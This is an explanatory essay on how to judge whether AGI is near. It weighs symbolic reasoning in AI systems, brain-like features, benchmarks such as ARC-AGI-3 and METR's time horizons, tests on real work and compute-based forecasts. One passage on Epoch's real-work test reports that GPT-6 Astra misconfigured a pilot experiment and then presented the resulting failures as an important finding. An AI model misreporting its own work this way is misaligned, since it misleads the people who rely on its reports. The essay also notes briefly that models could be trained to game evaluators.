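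AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written advice about which points to add, and GPT-4 by itself solved none. At the time, this was strong evidence for combining the two approaches. But the designers had given the engine its rules, and it could work only on problems that someone had translated into its geometric language.

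Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is much more general. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's logical rules. DeepMind trained a system called AlphaProof by having it search for proofs in Lean and learn from the ones that Lean accepted. AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad.

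A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or a geometry engine. Lean then became more useful for checking proofs after they were found. For example, an OpenAI model found its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version existed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Lean version made it possible to trust the result without relying on the model. Lean may still have contributed indirectly to the discovery, because a proof checker is a very reliable source of rewards for training.

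### Programs that a model writes

ARC-AGI-3 does not give the system the rules of its games, so designers cannot build them into an engine. The Schema harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has the model write the rules. It divides the work into deciding what the objects in a game are and finding how they change. The model writes its current theory as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan.

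In a game with a blue square, the model might begin with the rule that pressing "up" moves the square up one cell. If the square later stops at a grey cell, the program's prediction is wrong, and the model might add a rule that grey cells are walls. It can then use the program to search for a route without taking actions in the real game, and play only the route it chooses. Using fewer actions raises the score.

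With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.33 percent without it. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98 percent. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. Explicit rules also don't explain the whole improvement. The memory settings that OpenAI tested raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3 percent on their own, so better memory might account for about 25 points of the 82-point gain.

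Several entries to the 2026 ARC Prize competition also had a language model write code. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2 ran several agents that each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. It scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents kept notes of confirmed rules, rejected theories and scripts to reuse.

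In *No Silver Bullets*, Frieder attributes the results to many choices that worked together. Some had nothing to do with symbols. Frieder compressed the system's model, which had 176 billion weights, to fit the competition's hardware, and some submissions used further reinforcement learning. So a high score from an agent that writes programs doesn't show that writing programs caused it.

ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs' agent was the only one of three winners at the first milestone of the ARC-AGI-3 competition that wrote code, while the other two just chose each action. Tufa credited its progress to better underlying models and their ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools made the agent worse. It let the model choose how to represent each game.

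An agent may not need a full program of the rules either. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers with an agent that keeps a complete record of what it has seen and done, and writes code to search it. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, uses a similar external log in its harness and cites research in which this approach scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. Strands has a product to promote, but the result makes sense, because an agent that can look up what happened when it last pressed a button doesn't always need to work out the rule behind it.

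### AlexNot

If current AI mainly lacked symbols, a program made entirely of symbols might do well on ARC puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests this with AlexNot, which contains no neural network. For each puzzle, AlexNot looks for a short program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs.

AlexNot favours programs that are both short and accurate, on the theory that understanding something means being able to compress it. Suppose a puzzle has three examples, each with an output of 10 by 10 cells. A program that flips the grid from left to right is much shorter than one that lists all 300 output cells and, unlike the list, it works on new grids. AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors,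 based on simple ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search.

AlexNot alone solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 13.33 percent. It takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, so a dollar would pay for over 28,000 puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either approach alone. NVARC won with 24.03 percent, but that score was on the competition's final set of puzzles, so the difference gives only a rough idea of what AlexNot added.

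AlexNot shows that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles with very little computation, and that a person can read its reasoning. But a neural network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard in 2026, and the winning entry by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, according to Faisal. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. The comparison suggests that the hard part is choosing which of countless possible programs to try, and large networks have become far better at this than hand-written detectors.

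### Notation that a model invents

Some models now write in symbols without a harness that tells them to. ARC Prize found shorthand in GPT-6 Astra's game notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which apparently means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before, according to The Decoder.

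Astra used a compact notation in its notes without being asked to, which is better evidence of general ability than writing a program because a harness asks for one. But the notes are text that Astra wrote, and they don't show how the network processes them. A student can write correct algebra by imitating a textbook. Finding out whether the network itself handles variables requires looking at its internal activity.

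### Variables inside a network

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old babies strings of syllables such as "ga ti ga". The babies then listened longer to new strings with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new strings with the familiar pattern. Since the syllables were new, the babies must have learned something like the rule ABA. Marcus took this as evidence that babies can represent variables.

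Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave this kind of problem to Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two examples and an unfinished third, such as "lamp fork lamp, rain desk rain, shoe coin". These examples follow an ABA rule, so the model should continue with "shoe". If they followed an ABB rule, the correct answer would be "coin". The researchers chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on familiar associations between them. Llama answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

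Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three sets of attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that bring information from one word to another:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within an example. At the second "lamp", they look back to the first and pass on its position instead of its meaning, which marks the word as an A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" find that the earlier examples ended in A and predict that this one will too.
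3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is the A in the unfinished example, and return "shoe".

To test this account, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. They then copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into the other. This pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, though it should have changed nothing if the heads represented only the word. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most. Switching off other heads in the same layers had this effect only when nearly all of them were off.

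The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the first two sets of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject when only the logic should matter. The rule is also very simple, and a model could have this mechanism without being capable of more complicated reasoning.

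McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for structure in a wider range of tasks. They started from the problem of how a list of numbers can record who chased whom. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) in either order, so the sum can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each word's numbers by the numbers for its role in the sentence and then adding the results:

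representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f stands for a word and each r for its role, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the result. If the subject role is (1, 0), the object role is (0, 1), and W and b are left out, "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object give a grid with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping the animals gives the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the grid preserves the order.

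McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks had learned representations of this form without being designed to. The formula closely approximated representations in seven language models. When they replaced the activity for the input in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with the formula's output, the model's accuracy on arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar tasks hardly changed.

The researchers could also edit one part of a representation. When GPT-OSS was given the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the numbers that represented "3" in its role in the problem and added those for "8" in the same role. The model then answered −34, which is the answer to −2 + 8 × −4, instead of −14. They could also move an adjective from the object to the subject in the representation of a sentence, and the model would behave as if it had read the altered sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model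 responded as predicted 90.3 percent of the time.

The remaining tenth of cases is one reason McCoy and colleagues call networks only approximately symbolic. In another experiment that supports this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop. It got 71 percent exactly right from the original activity and 96 percent from the formula's cleaner version. The model seems to have a symbolic structure with noise in it, though the deviations might be useful for the many parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

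A network can have such representations and still fail a test of systematicity. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form orderly representations only for the combinations they were trained on. Language models are trained on an enormous number of combinations, which may be why they seem much more systematic than the networks of 2018.

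### Marcus's claim

Gary Marcus, the psychologist behind the experiment with babies, has long argued that AI needs explicit machinery for variables. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading models did better when they could run code, which is a symbolic tool. By 2026 he could have added Schema and many of the ARC Prize entries as examples. The usual reply is that nobody designed these models specially for symbols, and that a general network learned to use them.

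In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested that reply by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules and then swapping the internal activity for A and B. If a network had a variable, its answer should switch to the one the other rule requires. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but it switched every time after training on 100,000. It also switched much more often with a larger vocabulary or more rules.

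Changing the network's design made little difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols, and the answers still switched in about 90 to 100 percent of cases. They then tried a plain network with no attention, a kind that Marcus had doubted could learn such rules. Its answers switched every time in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training as a transformer.

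Varied data even helped with systematicity. In some experiments, each word appeared in training only as an A or only as a B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with 10,000 words passed. Variety seems to make learning the rule a better strategy than memorising each word's role.

The experiment has limits. The networks developed the heads that identify variables, but not the two later sets that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and nobody knows how the plain network does it. A researcher also designed the training task so that a symbolic rule would solve it. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to represent variables at all.

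Marcus seems right about symbols but mostly wrong about design. AI systems reason better with variables, programs and exact rules, and the people who dismissed these as relics of old AI were mistaken. An agent's code also runs on an interpreter that people built, which gives it a precision that the network lacks. But the move from AlphaGeometry to models that write proofs in ordinary language was a move away from the design he recommends. The phrase "without a special design" slightly overstates the reply's case, because developers deliberately put symbols into the training, though not the architecture, by using huge amounts of code and mathematics.

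Fodor and Pylyshyn might also say this evidence supports them. Yang and colleagues say it can be read as support for the view that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. McCoy and colleagues disagree that a successful network must really be a symbol system, because the networks they studied follow the rules only approximately. The dispute matters less for AGI than for psychology, because even if every AGI turns out to need something like variables, ordinary training can apparently produce them.

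### Which symbols are a sign of AGI

Variables inside a network may be important, but they are a poor sign that AGI is near. Li and Webb's plain network had about 17 million weights and could only complete five-word patterns, yet it passed their test for variables. This mechanism can appear long before anything close to general intelligence, as can the visual features that a photo-sorting program shares with the brain.

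Built-in symbolic engines are also weak evidence, because people have done much of the work in advance. AlphaGeometry's designers chose the rules, and a person had to translate each problem into a form the system could use. In Faisal's account of the 2026 results, ARC Prize says AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Such progress can be extremely valuable without showing that a system could decide what to formalise in an unfamiliar situation.

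Astra's notation is more relevant to AGI because Astra had to work out which things in a game were objects, which facts about them mattered and what the rules were. A person starting an unfamiliar job has to do the same. Schema is weaker evidence of this ability because its designers had already decided that the model should work like a physicist and write a program. The model still had to work out the content of each theory.

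Even so, ARC-AGI-3's exact rules suit symbolic reasoning. In an office, the rule that all invoices need a manager's signature may have exceptions that nobody has written down, and a new employee can't replay last month to test a theory about them. A model that could work out a useful set of rules there, and notice when to ignore them, would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near than another perfect score on a game.

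## How much should these signs change an estimate of how near AGI is?

Statisticians often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sign is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that AGI is near, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(sign | near) / P(sign | far)

If a sign is twice as probable when AGI is near as when it is far off, seeing it raises even odds to two to one, or a probability of 67 percent. A sign that is equally probable either way should not change the estimate. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can count how often a sign came before it, and people have to judge these probabilities instead. Writing them down at least shows which ones people disagree about.

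### A worked example

Take a feature such as the brain's pairing of a fast memory with a slow one, and let the sign be that today's leading AI systems have it. Say that AGI is "near" if it will arrive within five years, and let r be the probability that AGI must have the feature. All the numbers in this example are invented. If AGI is near and needs the feature, there is a 0.9 chance that current systems already have it (not 1, because developers might add it last). If AGI is near and doesn't need the feature, the chance is 0.4. If AGI is far off, the chance is 0.35. So

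P(sign | near) = 0.9r + 0.4(1 − r)

For someone who puts r at 0.3, this comes to 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6, which turns even odds into a 61 percent chance that AGI is near. If the feature is missing, the ratio is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.7, and the chance falls to 41 percent. Other values of r give different results from the same starting point:

| r | Chance that AGI is near if the feature appears | Chance if it is missing |
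|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 19% |

Advocates of brain-like AI often argue that AGI must be far off because current systems lack something the brain has. In the example, this argument has a large effect only on people who already believe AGI needs that feature. Its absence should hardly change the estimate of someone who is sure AGI doesn't need it.

A missing feature can also be evidence against the claim that AGI needs it. Suppose someone with r at 0.9 becomes convinced that AGI is near for other reasons, perhaps because AI systems are doing well in ordinary jobs. The feature would then be missing 10 percent of the time if AGI needs it and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, so r should fall to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06), or 0.6. Someone who started at 0.3 should end up at about 0.07.

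When signs tend to occur together, we can easily count the same evidence twice. With r at 0.3, one sign would raise the chance from 50 to 61 percent, and a second, unrelated sign of the same strength would raise it to 71 percent. But if every system with the first sign also has the second, the second adds nothing. Brain scores have this problem because they rise as language models learn grammar, so anyone who has read a model's grammatical answers should already expect a fairly high score.

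### What surveys and forecasts imply about r

No survey has included a direct question to researchers about r, but several have included related questions. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students, for a report on the future of AI research, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the percentage probably describes fewer than 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents this as a result about large language models, but AAAI asked more broadly about current AI approaches.

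Doubts about scaling don't imply a high r. Sutton, for example, wants to replace language models with a learning method that needn't copy the brain's. Someone can believe that AGI needs two more ideas as important as the transformer without having an opinion on whether the brain uses them.

The same survey included a question on the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent chose 50 percent or more, including 24.8 percent who chose 75 percent or more. The other 38.2 percent chose 25 percent or less. Since nobody fell between these groups, the options apparently jumped from 25 to 50, and someone who thought the answer was 40 would have had to round it. Slightly more than 55 percent of respondents answered questions on reasoning, so the 61.8 percent represents about 160 people.

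The percentage is also ambiguous. If a language model writes and runs a program, the share that depends on symbols could differ greatly depending on whether one counts code, computation or successful answers. Most respondents didn't define reasoning strictly either, since only 23.7 percent thought it required a formal system and solver. They also answered before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

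One practical reason to use symbols is that they can reduce the amount of data a system needs. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao describes a task in which a system answers questions about how objects in a picture are arranged. She says a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while her combination of a network and a symbolic program needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, it still reaches 92 percent. But saving data on one kind of problem doesn't show that AGI must have symbols. The same article quotes Sutton's view that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

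An older survey shows how badly experts can judge which approach will work. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers that four groups of experts gave in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. The experts could also select several research approaches that they thought might contribute most. According to results on the website of the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI) conference series, 47.9 percent chose cognitive science, more than any other approach. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience tied for second at 42.0 percent each.

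Artificial neural networks came next with 39.6 percent, followed by faster hardware with 37.3 and large data sets with 35.5. Language models came from combining those three. Whole-brain emulation got 29.0 percent and logic-based systems 21.3. The experts were roughly right about neural networks, but more of them expected the study of the mind or brain to matter, and the largest advances since have owed little to either. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, including 29 from a group of 100 leading researchers. Their answers also concern the route claim, not the necessity claim.

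Brain emulation is the most literal way to copy the brain. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave it a 1 percent chance of being the first successful route to human-level AI (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). Under the terms in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the answer is yes if a lasting, sane emulation based on a person's neural connections works before any other digital system matches most or all core human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer.

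A smaller group gave a similar forecast. The economist Robin Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that emulations will come before other forms of AGI. In 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning on *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a question Barnett posted.

These forecasts limit one version of r. If AGI had to be a copy of a whole brain, emulation would be certain to come first, so someone who accepts the 1 percent forecast can't consistently think there is more than a 1 percent chance that an AGI arriving by 2060 would have to be an emulation. But r could still be high for a learning rule or a type of memory.

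So r depends heavily on how specifically one describes the feature. It is close to 1 for "some way of learning on the job" if the definition of AGI requires that ability. It is lower for "a fast memory that trains a slow one", and lower still for "a hippocampus".

### Four tests of an indicator

A good indicator of AGI should track general ability across systems of different kinds, including systems whose developers didn't have the indicator in mind. A measure that works only within one family of models may fail on a new design. Brain scores also fail because they stop distinguishing language models from one another early in training.

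A useful indicator should also start to move early enough to give some warning, but it shouldn't reach its maximum years before AGI arrives, because after that it can't show how much time is left. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to almost perfect within months, so it gave little warning.

A sign of how near AGI is should be hard for developers to improve just by training for it. Once a score matters to customers or investors, companies have a reason to raise the score itself, and it may stop reflecting the ability it once did. Secret test questions help only partly, because developers can still train on similar problems.

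Finally, an indicator should add to what forecasters already know. Suppose that, across many models, an average of ordinary benchmarks correlates at 0.8 with success in real jobs and at 0.75 with brain scores. If brain scores are related to success in jobs only through the general ability that the benchmarks measure, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. A forecaster who already had the benchmark average would then gain nothing from the brain scores, even though a correlation of 0.6 looks impressive on its own. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have made the comparison with real ones.

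The signs of resemblance do quite differently on these tests:

| Indicator | Tracks general ability? | Moves early? | Resists training? | Adds to what is known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scores | Only at low levels of ability | Yes, but soon level off | No; training on brain recordings raises them | Very little |
| Cognitive profiles | Fairly well | Some abilities do; others stay at zero for years | Only if the tasks are private and varied | Yes; they reveal gaps that an average hides |
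| Architectural components | Poorly; Soar had more of them than GPT-4 | Yes; working systems had most of them long ago | No; developers can add them to a harness | Mainly the cause of an agent's failures |
| Symbolic reasoning | Variables don't; notation that a model invents may | Variables very early, invented notation late | Partly | A little, on unfamiliar tasks |

Cognitive profiles are the best of the four signs, although they are the least brain-like, because they compare what systems can do and ignore how they do it. Todd doubts that a perfect profile would be enough for AGI, since some missing abilities will be hard to benchmark. That seems likely, so profiles, like ARC-AGI-3, are better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it.

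The rating for invented notation is the least certain. Researchers have seen it in only a few models, and it could easily become a less reliable indicator if companies learned that compact algebraic notes impressed evaluators and trained models to produce them. A better test would be to check whether the notation helped the model solve the problem, for example by replacing it with ordinary prose and seeing whether the model did worse.

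### METR's time horizons

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do without comparing them with brains or minds at all. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. In a 2025 paper, its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

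Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model would complete 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work, and a model may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes.

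METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in mid-2029. At four months per doubling, which was closer to the pace of 2024 and early 2025, they would reach it in the second half of 2027.

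METR's time horizon is a better indicator than a brain score for at least two reasons: it has kept rising through several generations of models, and employers can understand its unit. But the tasks are mostly well-specified problems that a program can grade, and METR has had trouble finding enough long ones. In February 2026, it first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. A measure this uncertain can show that models are improving, but it gives little information about how far the latest one has come.

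### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a curve of the same shape as METR's:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model with a capability of 166 would score 83 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1 (the last two figures are invented). Epoch estimates C, D and α together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took few of the same tests.

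Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. These overall scores hide modest differences by field. Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by October 23 Fable 5.1 had an overall score of 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates like these can shift by a couple of points as results come in, so a lead of one or two points means little.

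The two measures differ mainly in how they determine a task's difficulty. METR uses the time people need to complete it, while Epoch infers it from which models succeed. Epoch's method lets it use far more benchmarks, but its scale has no human reference point. Epoch set the scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150. Astra scores 16 points higher, but nobody knows whether AGI would need 170 or 250.

### Tests on real work

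Epoch has also tested AI on its employees' work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried models on parts of his job. They failed every task, though he expected AI to succeed by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, in which six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

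The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since an employee who handed in the same work would have to redo it. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. To meet all ten 90 percent of the time, it would need a 99 percent chance of meeting each one.

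The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into a chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

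According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, on top of its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. At the end of a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the player finds out whether it has won, but nobody tells a researcher that an experiment was badly set up. A cognitive profile that tested metacognition well might have predicted Astra's mistake, which is a reason to think profiles can add to benchmark scores.

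Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. In the same month, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. They disagree partly because Mollick considers whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, excluding work with other people and the physical world, while Epoch considers whether it could hand over a task without checking the result.

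Epoch's tests cover only eleven tasks at one research organisation, a small sample of the world's jobs, and people have to grade the results by hand. The average can also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced acceptable charts at the first attempt most of the time, and now partly automates that work.

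The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. They count a project as automated if a client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The newer models also had better harnesses, so not all the improvement came from the models.

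A benchmark can use realistic tasks and still be a poor indicator of how near AGI is. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from a wide range of American jobs, which hundreds of experts helped to write. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained small. The tasks may have been too clearly defined, since a large part of many jobs is finding out what the task is. Companies also take time to adopt anything new, so slow economic change is only weak evidence that the models can't do the work.

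Failing a test of real work is strong evidence that a system isn't an AGI, but much weaker evidence that AGI is far off. Today's models would probably fail even if AGI were three years away. Suppose their chance of failing is 90 percent if AGI will arrive within five years and 99 percent if it won't. A forecaster who began with a 50 percent estimate of AGI within five years should lower it only to about 48 percent after seeing them fail. How fast the results are improving matters more, but measuring that requires repeating the same test over several years, and neither Epoch's tasks nor the Remote Labor Index has such a record yet.

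### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from the brain used the brain's computation as a yardstick, rather than the brain's design or abilities. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much.

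Her starting point was an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith that a computer could probably match the brain's abilities with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. A person lives about 10⁹ seconds in 32 years. One of Cotra's anchors therefore assumed that training would take about as much computation as a brain does in growing up:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

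At the other extreme, she estimated the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between. For these, she assumed that the finished system would use somewhat more computation than a brain, and used what researchers knew about neural networks to estimate how much training a system of that size would need. Combining the anchors gave a median date of about 2052.

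This method assumes only that engineers will eventually use computation about as effectively as evolution did, or less effectively by some factor that one can estimate. AGI's algorithms don't have to resemble the brain's. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that assumption in a 2021 essay, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. He cited Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict human-level computers by about 2010. Supercomputers had the power Moravec called for by then, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent.

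Cotra's median date is still a quarter of a century away, so we can't yet tell whether her forecast was too early, but her assumptions are easier to check. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as many as the childhood anchor, and GPT-4 was not transformative in her sense. That counts against the anchor, but she gave it only 5 percent of the weight.

Her largest error seems to have been about software. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch's researchers later estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Over five years, training becomes 4 times as efficient if the halving time is two and a half years, and about 180 times as efficient if it is eight months. If Epoch's estimate is right and also applies to general ability,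 her method gives a considerably earlier date.

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. Epoch has estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes about six years. Even a very rough estimate of the brain's computation can therefore give a useful date while growth is this fast. If shortages of money, chips or electricity slow that growth, the same uncertainty could amount to decades.

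In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, partly because she had begun to consider a lower bar for it, a system that could automate AI research and so speed up later progress. Todd would also watch for that ability, which he thinks could come before AI can do most other jobs. In early 2026 he estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that AI would have it before 2029.
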